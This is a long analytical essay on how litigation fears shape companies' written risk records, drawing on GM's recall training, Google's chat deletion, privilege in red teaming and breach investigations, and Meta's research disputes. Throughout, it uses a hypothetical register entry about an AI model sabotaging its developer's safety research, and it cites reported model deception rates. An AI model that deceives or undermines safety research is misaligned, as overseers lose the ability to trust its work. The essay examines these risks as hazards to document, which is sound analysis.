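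There is less evidence about customers. According to a Fox Business headline, the office of California's governor promoted a "partnership" with Anthropic that offered Claude to state agencies and local governments at half price. The state government was evidently willing to publicly associate itself with a company that talks about catastrophe, but the discount gave it another reason to do so.

A warning can even work as advertising. When a developer says publicly that a model is too good at hacking for general release, customers also learn that it is very good with computers. Altman's 2015 remark paired the warning with a prediction that "there will be great companies created" before the end. A developer that wants to sell to banks or governments may also benefit from a reputation for caution. EIN Presswire quotes Anthropic as saying, after the June order, that the government should be able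 to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Few companies would say that just after losing their newest products to such an order, and it probably made Anthropic look responsible.

These benefits come mostly from general statements. Saying "AI could be dangerous" makes a company sound thoughtful and its product sound powerful, but saying "we have not finished checking whether our safety tests work" makes it sound careless. A company could therefore talk about extinction in public and still be reluctant to put the details in its risk record. To separate these effects, researchers could show potential customers different versions of the same company's statement and ask which supplier they would choose. Comparing sales before and after a warning would not separate them.

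### Would silence have cost less?

Penalizing companies that disclose problems can help rivals that stay quiet. The first reported FTC demands and the European questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Google had also confirmed by September that their models had entered other companies' systems. The early focus on OpenAI and Anthropic looks like a penalty for speaking first, but it may also reflect their size and the seriousness of their incidents. The FTC's investigation also covers other AI companies, and people at some of them had received demands for testimony by late October.

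The San Francisco lawsuit gives less support to the idea that companies benefit from staying silent. The plaintiffs' opening quotes Zuckerberg only once, on "many important concerns" such as misuse and keeping control, which is milder than Altman's or Musk's remarks. The plaintiffs still sued Meta, although the softer wording may give them less to use against it in court.

Companies were also criticised for failing to notice or report incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs point out that OpenAI took days to discover the July break-in. Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had missed an incident for about three months. Reporters covering the investigations have mostly written about what the agencies want and how the companies replied, and little about whether companies will disclose less in future.

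A short calculation shows when criticism of silence is enough to make disclosure worthwhile. Let *c* be what a company loses by disclosing a problem, *q* the chance that somebody else reveals it if the company stays silent, and *s* the extra penalty for having hidden it. Disclosure costs less than silence if:

*c* < *q*(*c* + *s*)

If outsiders have a 50% chance of revealing a problem, the extra penalty for hiding it only has to exceed the damage from disclosing it. If the chance is 10%, the extra penalty has to be more than nine times that damage. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the July break-in and published it, so OpenAI could not have expected to keep that incident quiet for long. The Philadelphia police had only a piece of spam, so Anthropic could probably have avoided all criticism by saying nothing.

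For the invented entry, nothing has happened yet that a victim could notice, so the chance of exposure, *q*, is close to zero unless an employee speaks up or a court orders the company to hand over documents. If *q* is 1 in 1,000, the penalty for hiding the risk would have to be 999 times the loss from disclosing it. Public anger about late reports can push companies to disclose break-ins, but it puts almost no pressure on them to reveal a danger that only their own researchers have thought of.

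## Do companies write less because of these costs?

On January 31, 2008, General Motors engineers who worked on car interiors attended a training session on recalls. Most of it covered technical failures, such as ceiling trim that absorbed too little energy in a crash, but the last part covered how to write. One slide listed 69 "judgment words" and phrases to avoid, including a catch-all entry for anything with a biblical connotation. The slides became public as an exhibit to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), a settlement between GM and the federal road safety agency. The training is the best-documented case of a company teaching its engineers to write cautiously about danger.

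Nobody needs some of these phrases to describe a car, including "rolling sarcophagus", "Hindenburg" and "you're toast". But the list also contained "safety", "serious", "dangerous" and "catastrophic". Another slide suggested replacements:

| Instead of | GM suggested |
|---|---|
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Good or bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |
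| Safety | Has potential safety implications |

GM said in its defence that it encourages employees "to be factual in their statements", CNNMoney reported. Parts of the training support this. The slides contrast the comment "Scary for the customer" with a report that windshield wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes. The wiper report is far more useful to an engineer. GM also suggested "Visible crack 25mm long", which is better than a vague adjective.

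But "issue" is less precise than "problem", and GM had motives besides clarity. Design Engineering's *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn't use* quotes GM's warning that the word "defect" "can be regarded as a legal admission". The slides also reproduced a DaimlerChrysler memo that a plaintiff's lawyers had used at trial. In it, a manager warned that a survey the safety agency wanted could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored".

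These rules would remove most of the invented register entry about a model that undermines its developer's safety research. GM told engineers to leave out "speculations" and the word "catastrophic", which would remove the entry's cause and severity. The phrase "does not perform to design" only makes sense if there is a specification, and nobody has specified how inclined a model should be to sabotage research. GM also told engineers to make sure that the risks they identified were "addressed and closed out". That is good advice for a problem with ceiling trim, but an engineer who can't resolve a risk may decide not to record it.

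In *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, Friedman (2014) criticised the training on behalf of the agency, which he then ran. He said it discouraged words that engineers need when they report a suspected problem to their superiors. GM paid a $35 million penalty, the maximum for a related series of violations, for reporting a defective ignition switch too late, not for the training. Friedman said only that the training "could have compounded" the problems behind the delay.

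The settlement required GM to disavow the offending statements in its future training. Two other terms in NHTSA's order are more relevant to speculative risks. GM could no longer use the lack of a precise cause for a defect as a reason to postpone a recall meeting. For a year, it also had to send the agency a monthly list of every safety issue it was considering for cars already on the road. No American AI law requires a developer to submit a list of the safety issues it is still considering.

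### How GM's staff recorded the ignition switch

The ignition switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars, turned too easily from "run" to "accessory", for example when a driver's knee hit the key. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. GM's engineers knew about the stalls by 2004, but the company did not begin a recall until February 2014. GM attributed 13 deaths to the switch. Viscusi notes that the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015.

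GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, found that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. As a result, many committee meetings left no clear record of who attended or what they decided. No witness could name a lawyer who had told employees not to take notes, and Valukas found no document containing that instruction. He compared the belief to an urban myth that employees had passed on for years.

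Witnesses also described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others to indicate that someone else was responsible. A register with a named owner for each risk would have made it harder to shift responsibility this way.

GM's staff avoided at least one word because of who might read it. In February 2005, GM sent dealers a notice that the ignition could turn off and the car could "stall". A draft service bulletin later that year also said "stall", but GM's product investigators removed the word before the bulletin went to dealers and the safety agency in December. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quotes Valukas's explanation that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that the car needed a recall.

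Even so, reluctance to write explains only part of the delay. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that the engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not consider them a safety issue. According to his report, quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, GM staff generally thought a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. The engineers didn't know that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags, so they can't have deliberately left that danger out of the record.

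By September 2012, this explanation no longer applied. Friedman quoted an email from that month in which a GM engineer wrote that a driver's knee could turn the ignition off, and that "the airbags will not deploy" when it is off. This factual statement contains none of the 69 discouraged words, yet GM still took 17 months to report the defect. Engineers could describe this danger within GM's rules because they understood how it worked, whereas nobody understands how a speculative risk would work.

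Written legal warnings did not speed up GM's response either. By 2011, GM's outside lawyers had warned about the risk of punitive damages. In 2013, another evaluation warned that a plaintiff could argue that GM had done essentially nothing for nine years, but senior lawyers at the company didn't take it to the general counsel. This is some evidence against Casper's 6D effect, which depends on a company's lawyers pressing for a fix once somebody has documented a danger.

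The most damaging gap in GM's records may have had nothing to do with lawyers. In 2006, the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. Investigators then spent years trying to work out why newer cars had far fewer accidents of this kind, and the engineer told them he had never changed the switch. In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two switches apart and found the difference, which GM's own records should have shown.

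### Verdicts, deadlines and budgets

Viscusi suggests that GM learned from earlier verdicts to avoid frank discussion of risk. He calls this "a reasonable hypothesis" and acknowledges that nobody knows whether it is right. The DaimlerChrysler memo in the training slides supports his explanation, because it shows that GM was using another company's trial to teach its engineers. But the slides restrict which words engineers use, whereas Viscusi's main concern is that companies stopped comparing the costs and benefits of safety features.

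The record of GM's ignition switch is suggestive here. GM estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, but there is no public sign that anyone there estimated how many lives it would save. Viscusi values the 13 deaths at $118 million, using the Transportation Department's figure of $9.1 million per life, so the recall would have been worth its cost even before counting injuries. His calculation relies on hindsight, since GM could not have known in 2007 how many people would die.

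The duty to report defects is another possible explanation. A car maker must notify the agency within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety, so an engineer who writes "defect" and "safety" in the same sentence comes close to triggering that deadline. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, told the Canadian Press that every car company banned the word "defect" for this reason. Even if every company did ban the word, that wouldn't prove the deadline was the reason, because all American car makers also face the same juries.

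The individual words are better clues. GM's staff removed "stall" from the bulletin because the regulator might notice it. "Rolling sarcophagus" has no significance under the reporting rules, so GM was probably thinking of jurors or reporters when it put that phrase on the list. Fox Business' *GM to engineers* describes a slide in which GM asked engineers how they would react if a newspaper or television station reported what they had written.

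Cost also influenced GM's engineers, who saw the stalls as an inconvenience to customers and so debated whether each possible repair was worth its price. Valukas found that GM had cut staff sharply and that employees heard two contradictory messages, "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and "cost is everything". Some were reluctant to raise problems that might delay a new car. Employees under such pressure have reason to keep quiet even if they never think about a jury.

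Researchers could separate these motives by comparing engineers in the United States with colleagues in countries that have recall deadlines but no punitive damages. If both groups avoid the word "defect", the deadline is probably the main reason. If only the Americans avoid it, Viscusi's explanation looks much stronger.

AI developers face similar deadlines under the state laws on critical safety incidents, which include some kinds of deception by a model. Engineers may therefore learn to write "unexpected output" instead of "deception".

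### Google's disappearing chats

GM mainly changed the words its engineers used, while Google also let messages disappear. *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025) describes a 2008 memo in which Google's lawyer Kent Walker warned employees about documents that might be "used against" the company and announced that Google would keep certain chats for a shorter time. Edelman is a critic of Google, but court rulings support much of his account.

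Google's lawyers also gave employees live training called "Communicate with Care". Sidley's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2023) summarises federal judge James Donato's ruling on this training. One rule in the training, "Avoid Communicating When Angry or Tired", is sensible advice in any office. But Google also warned employees that a colleague could copy an "off the record" chat into an email or document, where it would survive.

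Google's system deleted chats after 24 hours if their history was off, and turning it on saved only later messages. The Justice Department (2023) argued that Google should have stopped the deletion in mid-2019, when the company expected the government to sue. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* describes chats in which employees asked each other to turn the history off before discussing sensitive subjects, including one who wrote "pls turn off history".

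Three federal judges criticised Google. Donato found that it had intentionally failed to preserve evidence and allowed jurors to presume that the missing chats were unfavourable to it. Judge Leonie Brinkema described a "systematic disregard" of the rules on evidence, according to Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was surprised by how far Google went "to avoid creating a paper trail". He declined to punish Google because the government had proved its case without the chats, Above the Law (2024) reports.

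Mehta also thought it "no wonder" that the case lacked openly anticompetitive messages. This is the closest any of these judges came to finding that a writing policy had changed a company's records. But he could not know what the deleted chats said, and the case would also have lacked such messages if employees had never written any.

The Google cases concerned competition law, so nobody's physical safety depended on the missing messages. None of the rulings was about safety research at Google DeepMind. But an engineer at an AI company might use chat to first mention a half-formed worry about sabotage. If the software deletes the conversation a day later, the worry will not be in the risk register unless somebody has already copied it there.

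### What AI developers publish

The leading AI developers have published a good deal about speculative risks. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and its prospectus both discuss the hazard in the invented entry, and a comparison shows how much detail each gives:

| Field | Invented entry | Anthropic's February report | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Model undermines safety research | Sabotage by a model | Misaligned models could undermine safety research |
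| Cause | Model writes research code; mechanism unproven | Persistent dangerous goals, occasional ones, or innocent mistakes | Models write a growing share of the code and do more of the research |
| Likelihood | Not estimable | "Very low but not negligible" | No figure |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more | Possible harm to the company's work and business |

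Anthropic's report is more specific about cause and severity than the invented entry, so fear of lawsuits has not stopped the company from writing down even the details of this danger. But neither of Anthropic's documents is designed to track unfinished work, so we can't tell from them whether the company's internal records give each risk an owner, an action and a status.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards for "tracked" categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible and measurable, among other conditions. Some risks that don't qualify go into "research categories". One of these categories covers models that undermine their own safeguards, for instance by planting vulnerabilities in the safeguards' code. OpenAI has thus published a hazard very similar to the invented one,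 but in a category with weaker obligations.

This is a reasonable way to separate guesses from measured dangers. But a risk can stay in the weaker category until someone develops a good test for it, so the company has less reason to develop one quickly.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that might reason well enough to undermine human control. It suggests automatically monitoring the written reasoning of the first such models, but leaves safeguards for models whose reasoning people can't monitor to further research.

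These frameworks describe what some future model might do, but they don't record what the company currently suspects about a particular model or who has to investigate. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, come closer but give the most detail about what the company has measured. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reported signs of deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. Nobody can calculate a rate like this for a kind of sabotage that no test has detected.

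Companies write these public documents knowing that lawyers, investors and rivals will read them. A company may be franker in private, or it may publish a general warning while telling its engineers to keep the details out of writing.

### What former employees describe

Anthropic's redactions, sometimes cited as evidence of reticence, are weak evidence that a company writes less, because it has to write a passage before it can redact it.

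Employees' accounts are more useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. He was describing publication, so his colleagues may still have written freely for one another, although people may put less effort into research they expect the company to hold back. His account suggests that concerns about public image and politics may restrict writing as much as fear of lawsuits does.

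The most recent account comes from David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

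Robinson objected to how OpenAI finds risks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him describing a company that thrives "by trial and error", looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures are growing as models become more capable.

If he is right, such a company's records will describe past failures much better than failures that haven't happened yet. A team with a week to finish a launch report will probably spend it on test results, and may never get to a danger that nobody knows how to test for. The team would then leave out the speculative entry for lack of time, and a law that kept such entries from juries would not change that.

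Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. It found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the remaining researchers may think harder about what they write and who they send it to.

### How to measure entries that nobody wrote

The public knows about GM's training because regulators investigated a fatal delay, and about Google's chats because its opponents sued. If another company gave the same training and never had a scandal, its slides are probably still confidential. The known cases show that companies sometimes discourage writing, but not how many do it or how much goes unrecorded as a result.

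A risk's absence from a register is as ambiguous as its absence from a public report. Employees may have been afraid to record the risk, been unaware of it, or considered it and judged it implausible. To tell which, a researcher needs evidence from outside the register of what employees were worried about.

The simplest approach is a confidential survey. A researcher would ask each member of a safety team to name the most serious ways the company's models could cause a catastrophe, then check the answers against the register. The results might look like this:

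| Type of risk (invented figures) | Named by staff | Also in the register | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by direct evidence | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Speculative | 30 | 6 | 20% |

The difference between the rows matters more than either percentage, because careless record-keeping would lower both. But fear is only one possible cause. A form that requires a numerical likelihood would also discourage speculative entries, so the researcher would have to ask employees why they left a risk out.

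Employees may not say honestly, even in confidence, whether they have left a safety concern out of writing for legal reasons. A list experiment avoids asking them directly. Half of the employees, chosen at random, see four harmless statements about their work and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I have left a safety concern out of writing for legal reasons." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of employees have done so.

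However, list experiments need many participants. If answers typically vary by about one statement, two groups of 100 would give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so an estimate of 30% would mean the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 58%. Two groups of 1,000 would narrow the margin to about nine points, but no single developer probably has 2,000 safety researchers, so several companies would have to take part. Their lawyers might object that the results could become evidence.

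Researchers could also compare entries from before and after a lawsuit. Suppose a developer's staff record 12 speculative risks per month before a lawsuit and seven per month afterwards, while the figure at similar companies falls from 10 to nine. The lawsuit would appear to have reduced entries by about four per month. But lawsuits often follow accidents, and accidents give engineers new risks to record, which could hide the effect. The November 2026 suit against five leading developers is a poor test because it leaves few similar companies for comparison.

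A new law or court ruling would be a better starting point for a study, since it doesn't depend on one company's accident. Researchers should measure more than the number of entries, because a register could stay the same length while employees stopped naming owners, left likelihoods blank or moved the substantive discussion to chats that disappear.

An experiment with a fictional hazard would avoid most of these problems, because no company would have to open its files. Researchers could give half of a group of engineers a short lesson based on GM's slides, then show the whole group the same ambiguous test results from an imaginary model and ask each engineer to write a register entry. Other engineers would then read the entries and decide what to investigate first. If they overlooked the danger more often in entries by people who had taken the lesson, careful writing would measurably reduce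 safety, whatever the company's reason for teaching it.

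## Does attorney–client privilege produce franker analysis or hidden analysis?

A company can let its engineers write freely under lawyers' direction, instead of teaching them to write less, and hope to keep what they write from its opponents. In American law, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. A judge can still order the company to hand over work product if the other side badly needs it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere.

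The US Supreme Court said in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege exists to encourage "full and frank communication" between lawyers and clients. But being frank with a lawyer doesn't necessarily help the engineers who have to fix the problem.

### How lawyers would take over the entry

*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* (Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke) describes a procedure for red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its failures. A law firm contracts with the testers to help it give legal advice, and the testers link each finding to a possible legal consequence. Only employees who need the results receive them. The company's ordinary testing continues separately, with different people. The testers needn't be lawyers, because courts have extended privilege to experts who help a lawyer understand a technical subject. The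 leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), involved an accountant.

A company could apply the same steps to the invented register entry about a model that undermines its developer's safety research:

| Step | For the invented entry | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Counsel commissions the analysis | A law firm asks whether releasing the model would be negligent, and hires engineers to rerun the key experiments | The company would have rerun them anyway |
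| Few people see it | The results go to the general counsel, the head of safety research and two or three engineers | The whole safety team gets a copy |
| Business records stay separate | Ordinary test results go in the risk register, and the law firm keeps its own file | The same people write both, in nearly the same words |

### What privilege cannot cover

Privilege protects what people tell the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. If the model wrote most of the code for a safety test, a plaintiff can question an engineer under oath about that, even if the engineer learned it from a privileged report.

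Privilege also rarely covers routine work. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe the case of Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer that suffered a data breach in 2015. Premera tried to withhold security audits from the two previous years because lawyers had supervised them. The judge refused, calling the audits "normal business functions". A risk register that a safety team updates every month looks much like those audits. Work-product protection is even less likely to apply, since a company can't reasonably expect a lawsuit over an accident that hasn't happened. In one exception, the restaurant chain Arby's kept its communications with a security consultant privileged because its lawyer had hired the consultant solely to help judge whether the company complied with a payment-card standard.

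Sharing a report widely can also destroy the protection. After a hacker stole data on 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they commissioned an investigation from the security company Mandiant. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers first, but it later reached the board and dozens of technical employees. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it. The bank couldn't show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. Mandiant already had a contract for almost identical services before the breach, and Capital One had first paid for them from a "business critical" budget.

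To act on the invented entry, the head of safety research has to tell the engineers who maintain the test software, the people who will write an independent version, and whoever decides on the release. Each additional reader makes the analysis look more like ordinary engineering, which weakens the claim to privilege. But if only five people see it, they may not include the engineer who would have recognised the fault.

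In the earlier cost model, privilege can save the company money while limited circulation exposes society to more expected harm. Suppose privilege gives the company a 50% chance of keeping the entry from a jury, but the entry removes only a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth because fewer engineers see it. Recording the risk then leaves the company about $2.7 million worse off, compared with $3.25 million without privilege, a saving of more than half a million dollars. But if the accident would cost society $100 billion, the entry now prevents $50 million of expected harm instead of $100 million.

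Eichen and colleagues warn that disclosing even a summary can waive privilege over the findings behind it, so they consider it safest to disclose nothing, or as little as possible. Yet the California, New York and Illinois laws require large developers to submit summaries of their risk assessments. American courts disagree about whether a company that gives a privileged document to the government can still withhold it from private plaintiffs. A cautious lawyer would therefore keep the summary vague, which makes it less useful to the regulator.

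### Privileged red teaming

Careful red teamers record in detail what they tried, what the model did, and what might fix any flaws they found. The argument for privilege here is that it would let them keep full notes without giving a plaintiff proof that the company knew about a flaw.

The claim of privilege is strongest when a test answers a legal question, such as whether a hiring model discriminates. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the law firm DLA Piper runs such tests. Lawyers list the areas of law that apply to a product, write prompts intended to provoke violations, and score the answers from 1 to 5. Another model then generates thousands more prompts. The paper doesn't discuss privilege, but its method creates the link between tests and legal advice that a court would look for.

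The method suits a shop's chatbot better than the hypothetical entry, which concerns a model corrupting its developer's research. No customer prompt would reveal that corruption, and few established areas of law deal with it. Counsel could ask whether the risk counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53, which is a legal question. But the company would need to rerun the experiments whatever the answer, so a judge might well see the reruns as ordinary safety work.

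Eichen and colleagues, writing while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, noted that no court had directly ruled on privilege for AI red teaming. They thought privilege would probably apply if lawyers directed the tests to give legal advice. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge protected prompts that authors' lawyers had typed into ChatGPT while preparing a copyright claim. Those lawyers were already planning to sue, but a developer testing its model before release is in much the same position as Premera was with its audits.

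AI developers also make their privilege claims harder to sustain by publishing reassuring test results when they release a model. Courts don't let a party rely on the favourable part of a privileged analysis while hiding the rest. A company that wants to keep its red teaming confidential may therefore have to give up citing it as evidence of safety.

### A privilege for self-criticism

Some defendants have asked courts to apply the self-critical analysis privilege, which would not depend on a lawyer's involvement. It comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice case in Washington, D.C. After a patient died, the estate asked for records of the meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed the patient's care. The judge refused, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another honestly if a plaintiff could later quote them. The estate could have obtained the records only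 by showing exceptional need.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a company to give an injured seaman the minutes of its ship's safety committee from before his accident. The court didn't decide whether a privilege for self-critical analysis exists, but held that such a privilege could not cover routine pre-accident safety reviews. It doubted that the risk of disclosure would stop companies from holding these reviews, because they already have good reasons to hold them, including the wish to avoid accidents and lawsuits. It also observed that companies rarely expect the reviews to stay confidential.

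The Supreme Court had shown similar scepticism two years earlier in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, when it refused to create a privilege for confidential reviews of professors seeking tenure. It did so partly because it doubted that academics would stop being candid if their reviews could be disclosed. Many states have since protected hospital peer review by statute, but few courts accept a general privilege for self-criticism.

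*Dowling* weakens a California developer's case for protecting its risk register, at least in federal court, because the invented entry records a danger before any accident, as part of regular safety work. But the court's reasoning is less convincing for speculative catastrophes than for shipboard injuries. A cruise line sees injuries often and pays for most of them, so a safety committee can save it money. In the earlier cost model, the AI developer loses money by recording the risk even if no jury ever sees the entry.

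That doesn't justify a new privilege. The company might still not write the entry, and victims would lose some of their best evidence.

### What happened to breach reports

The best evidence of how lawyers' control affects technical work comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They took notes because recording made participants uncomfortable, and later sent everyone a summary to check.

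None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a breach, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer obtained written reports about three-quarters of the time before the *Capital One* ruling, and about a quarter of the time or less afterwards.

When investigators did write a report, lawyers helped to edit it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who objected to a statement that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers especially disliked written recommendations, because if an investigator proposes nine improvements and the company makes three, the next plaintiff can ask about the other six.

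The investigators thought this made companies less secure. Without a report, technical staff can't show managers that an outside expert supported their request for money, and nobody can check a year later whether the company followed the advice. Some advice is also impractical to give by telephone, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses, an example one investigator gave. During investigations, lawyers often asked the employees who knew the systems best to leave the call once they had answered a question.

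Lawyers were most willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good. The worst failures were therefore the least documented, even though other companies could have learned the most from them.

Many of the lawyers replied that an oral briefing was enough, or that they could summarise the findings in their own privileged memo. Others disagreed, and investigators complained that lawyers made mistakes when passing on technical advice. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that lawyers exaggerate the danger of lawsuits, since most breaches never lead to one. Concern about privilege also keeps lawyers in charge of a profitable business.

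Interviews can't establish how common these practices are or prove that privilege caused them. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) adds data on commercial relationships and a workshop to test its conclusions, but the same team appears to have used the same 69 interviews, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

The results also don't show that weaker privilege would produce better records. Mandiant wrote a thorough report for Capital One when the lawyers expected to keep it confidential, and many lawyers stopped commissioning reports after learning that the reports might not stay confidential. Uncertain protection seems to have been worse for record-keeping than either reliable protection or none. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose a stronger privilege for breach-response work, one that companies would keep even if they shared the work with insurers or regulators.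 In exchange, companies would have to disclose standard forensic facts that plaintiffs could use.

Insurers could also give companies a financial reason to put their findings in writing. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim over an AI incident.

The findings about work done *before* a breach are less dramatic but more relevant to the invented entry. Companies can rarely keep this work privileged, but most people in the study thought companies did it anyway, because preventing a breach mattered more than the small risk of creating a damaging document. The lack of privilege mainly affected wording. Lawyers objected to bright red "high-risk" labels, and one told testers to leave a terrible assessment in draft. Schwarcz and colleagues left pre-breach work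 out of their proposed privilege because they found little evidence that companies needed the protection.

This seriously weakens the argument that engineers will record AI risks only under privilege. But a security audit usually finds faults that a company can fix within weeks, whereas research on a model's hidden tendencies may produce nothing useful for years. Softer wording also does more damage to a speculative entry. An engineer can check a vulnerable server even if the audit describes it as "suboptimal", but if a lawyer changes "the model may undermine our safety tests" to "code quality requires monitoring", the record no longer describes the risk.

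### When lawyers direct the research

Lawyers for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson went much further than editing. They planned to route scientific reports through counsel so that the company could claim privilege, according to a 1995 study of leaked company documents by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, including Lisa Bero and Stanton Glantz. In a 1985 memo, one lawyer recommended removing research files as "deadwood" and advised staff not to make notes about the removal.

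American courts eventually exposed much of this material through the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud. In 1998, a Minnesota judge ordered tobacco companies to hand over about 39,000 documents. In 2006, a federal judge found that lawyers had told the industry's scientists which research to do and which to avoid. These cases show how a company can use legal advice to control what its scientists find out. They are a poor guide to how an AI developer would treat an honest guess, because the tobacco companies knew that their products killed people.

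A current dispute over Meta's research on teenagers is closer to an AI developer's situation. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it broke consumer protection law. During discovery, the District received four documents in which Meta researchers described their lawyers' advice, but Meta then claimed privilege and took them back. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the lawyers had advised researchers to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability, and had tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents.

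Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability in related lawsuits, but did not decide whether it had done so. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta described the exchanges as "routine, appropriate". *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and quotes the judge's phrase "sleight of hand".

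Two California courts considered the same four documents that month, and both reached the opposite conclusion from Williams. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports the federal ruling, and the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes both courts at length. The federal judge had the employees' sworn statements, which Williams had declined to consider, and noted that the versions from before and after the advice still existed. The state judge held that lawyers may confidentially advise a client on the direction of its future research, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

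Courts still disagree about whether the exception applies. In June a federal magistrate judge again refused to apply it, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In July the District's appeals court left Williams's ruling in place without endorsing her reasoning. To get the ruling overturned, Meta had to show that the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion (MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026)).

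Business groups argue that Williams's reasoning threatens ordinary legal advice. LCJ's *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege* says that companies rely on candid assessments of legal risk, and that the exception requires evidence that the client hired the lawyer to further a crime or fraud. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that lawyers routinely correct documents that present one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. It cites advice that employees should say so when they are giving an opinion that goes beyond what they know.

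That is good advice for a speculative risk, because it keeps the idea in the record. The Chamber's argument is much stronger for edits than for cancelled research. If a lawyer tones down an entry and the company keeps the original, a court can compare the two, but there are no earlier results to compare if a lawyer persuades the company not to rerun its safety experiments. Under the California state ruling, a plaintiff could tell the jury that the company never reran the experiments, but could not see the advice that led to that decision.

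### Keeping the hazard out of the legal file

A company can get legal advice without giving its lawyers control of the entry. Engineers keep the hazard and the planned work in an ordinary risk record, and the lawyers put their opinions in a separate memo:

| In the working record | In counsel's privileged memo |
|---|---|
| The model may undermine safety research; mechanism unproven | Does this count as a catastrophic risk under state law? |
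| Rerun the key experiments, with an owner and a deadline | Would releasing the model before then be negligent? |
| The results, including failed or unclear tests | What must the company tell regulators and investors? |

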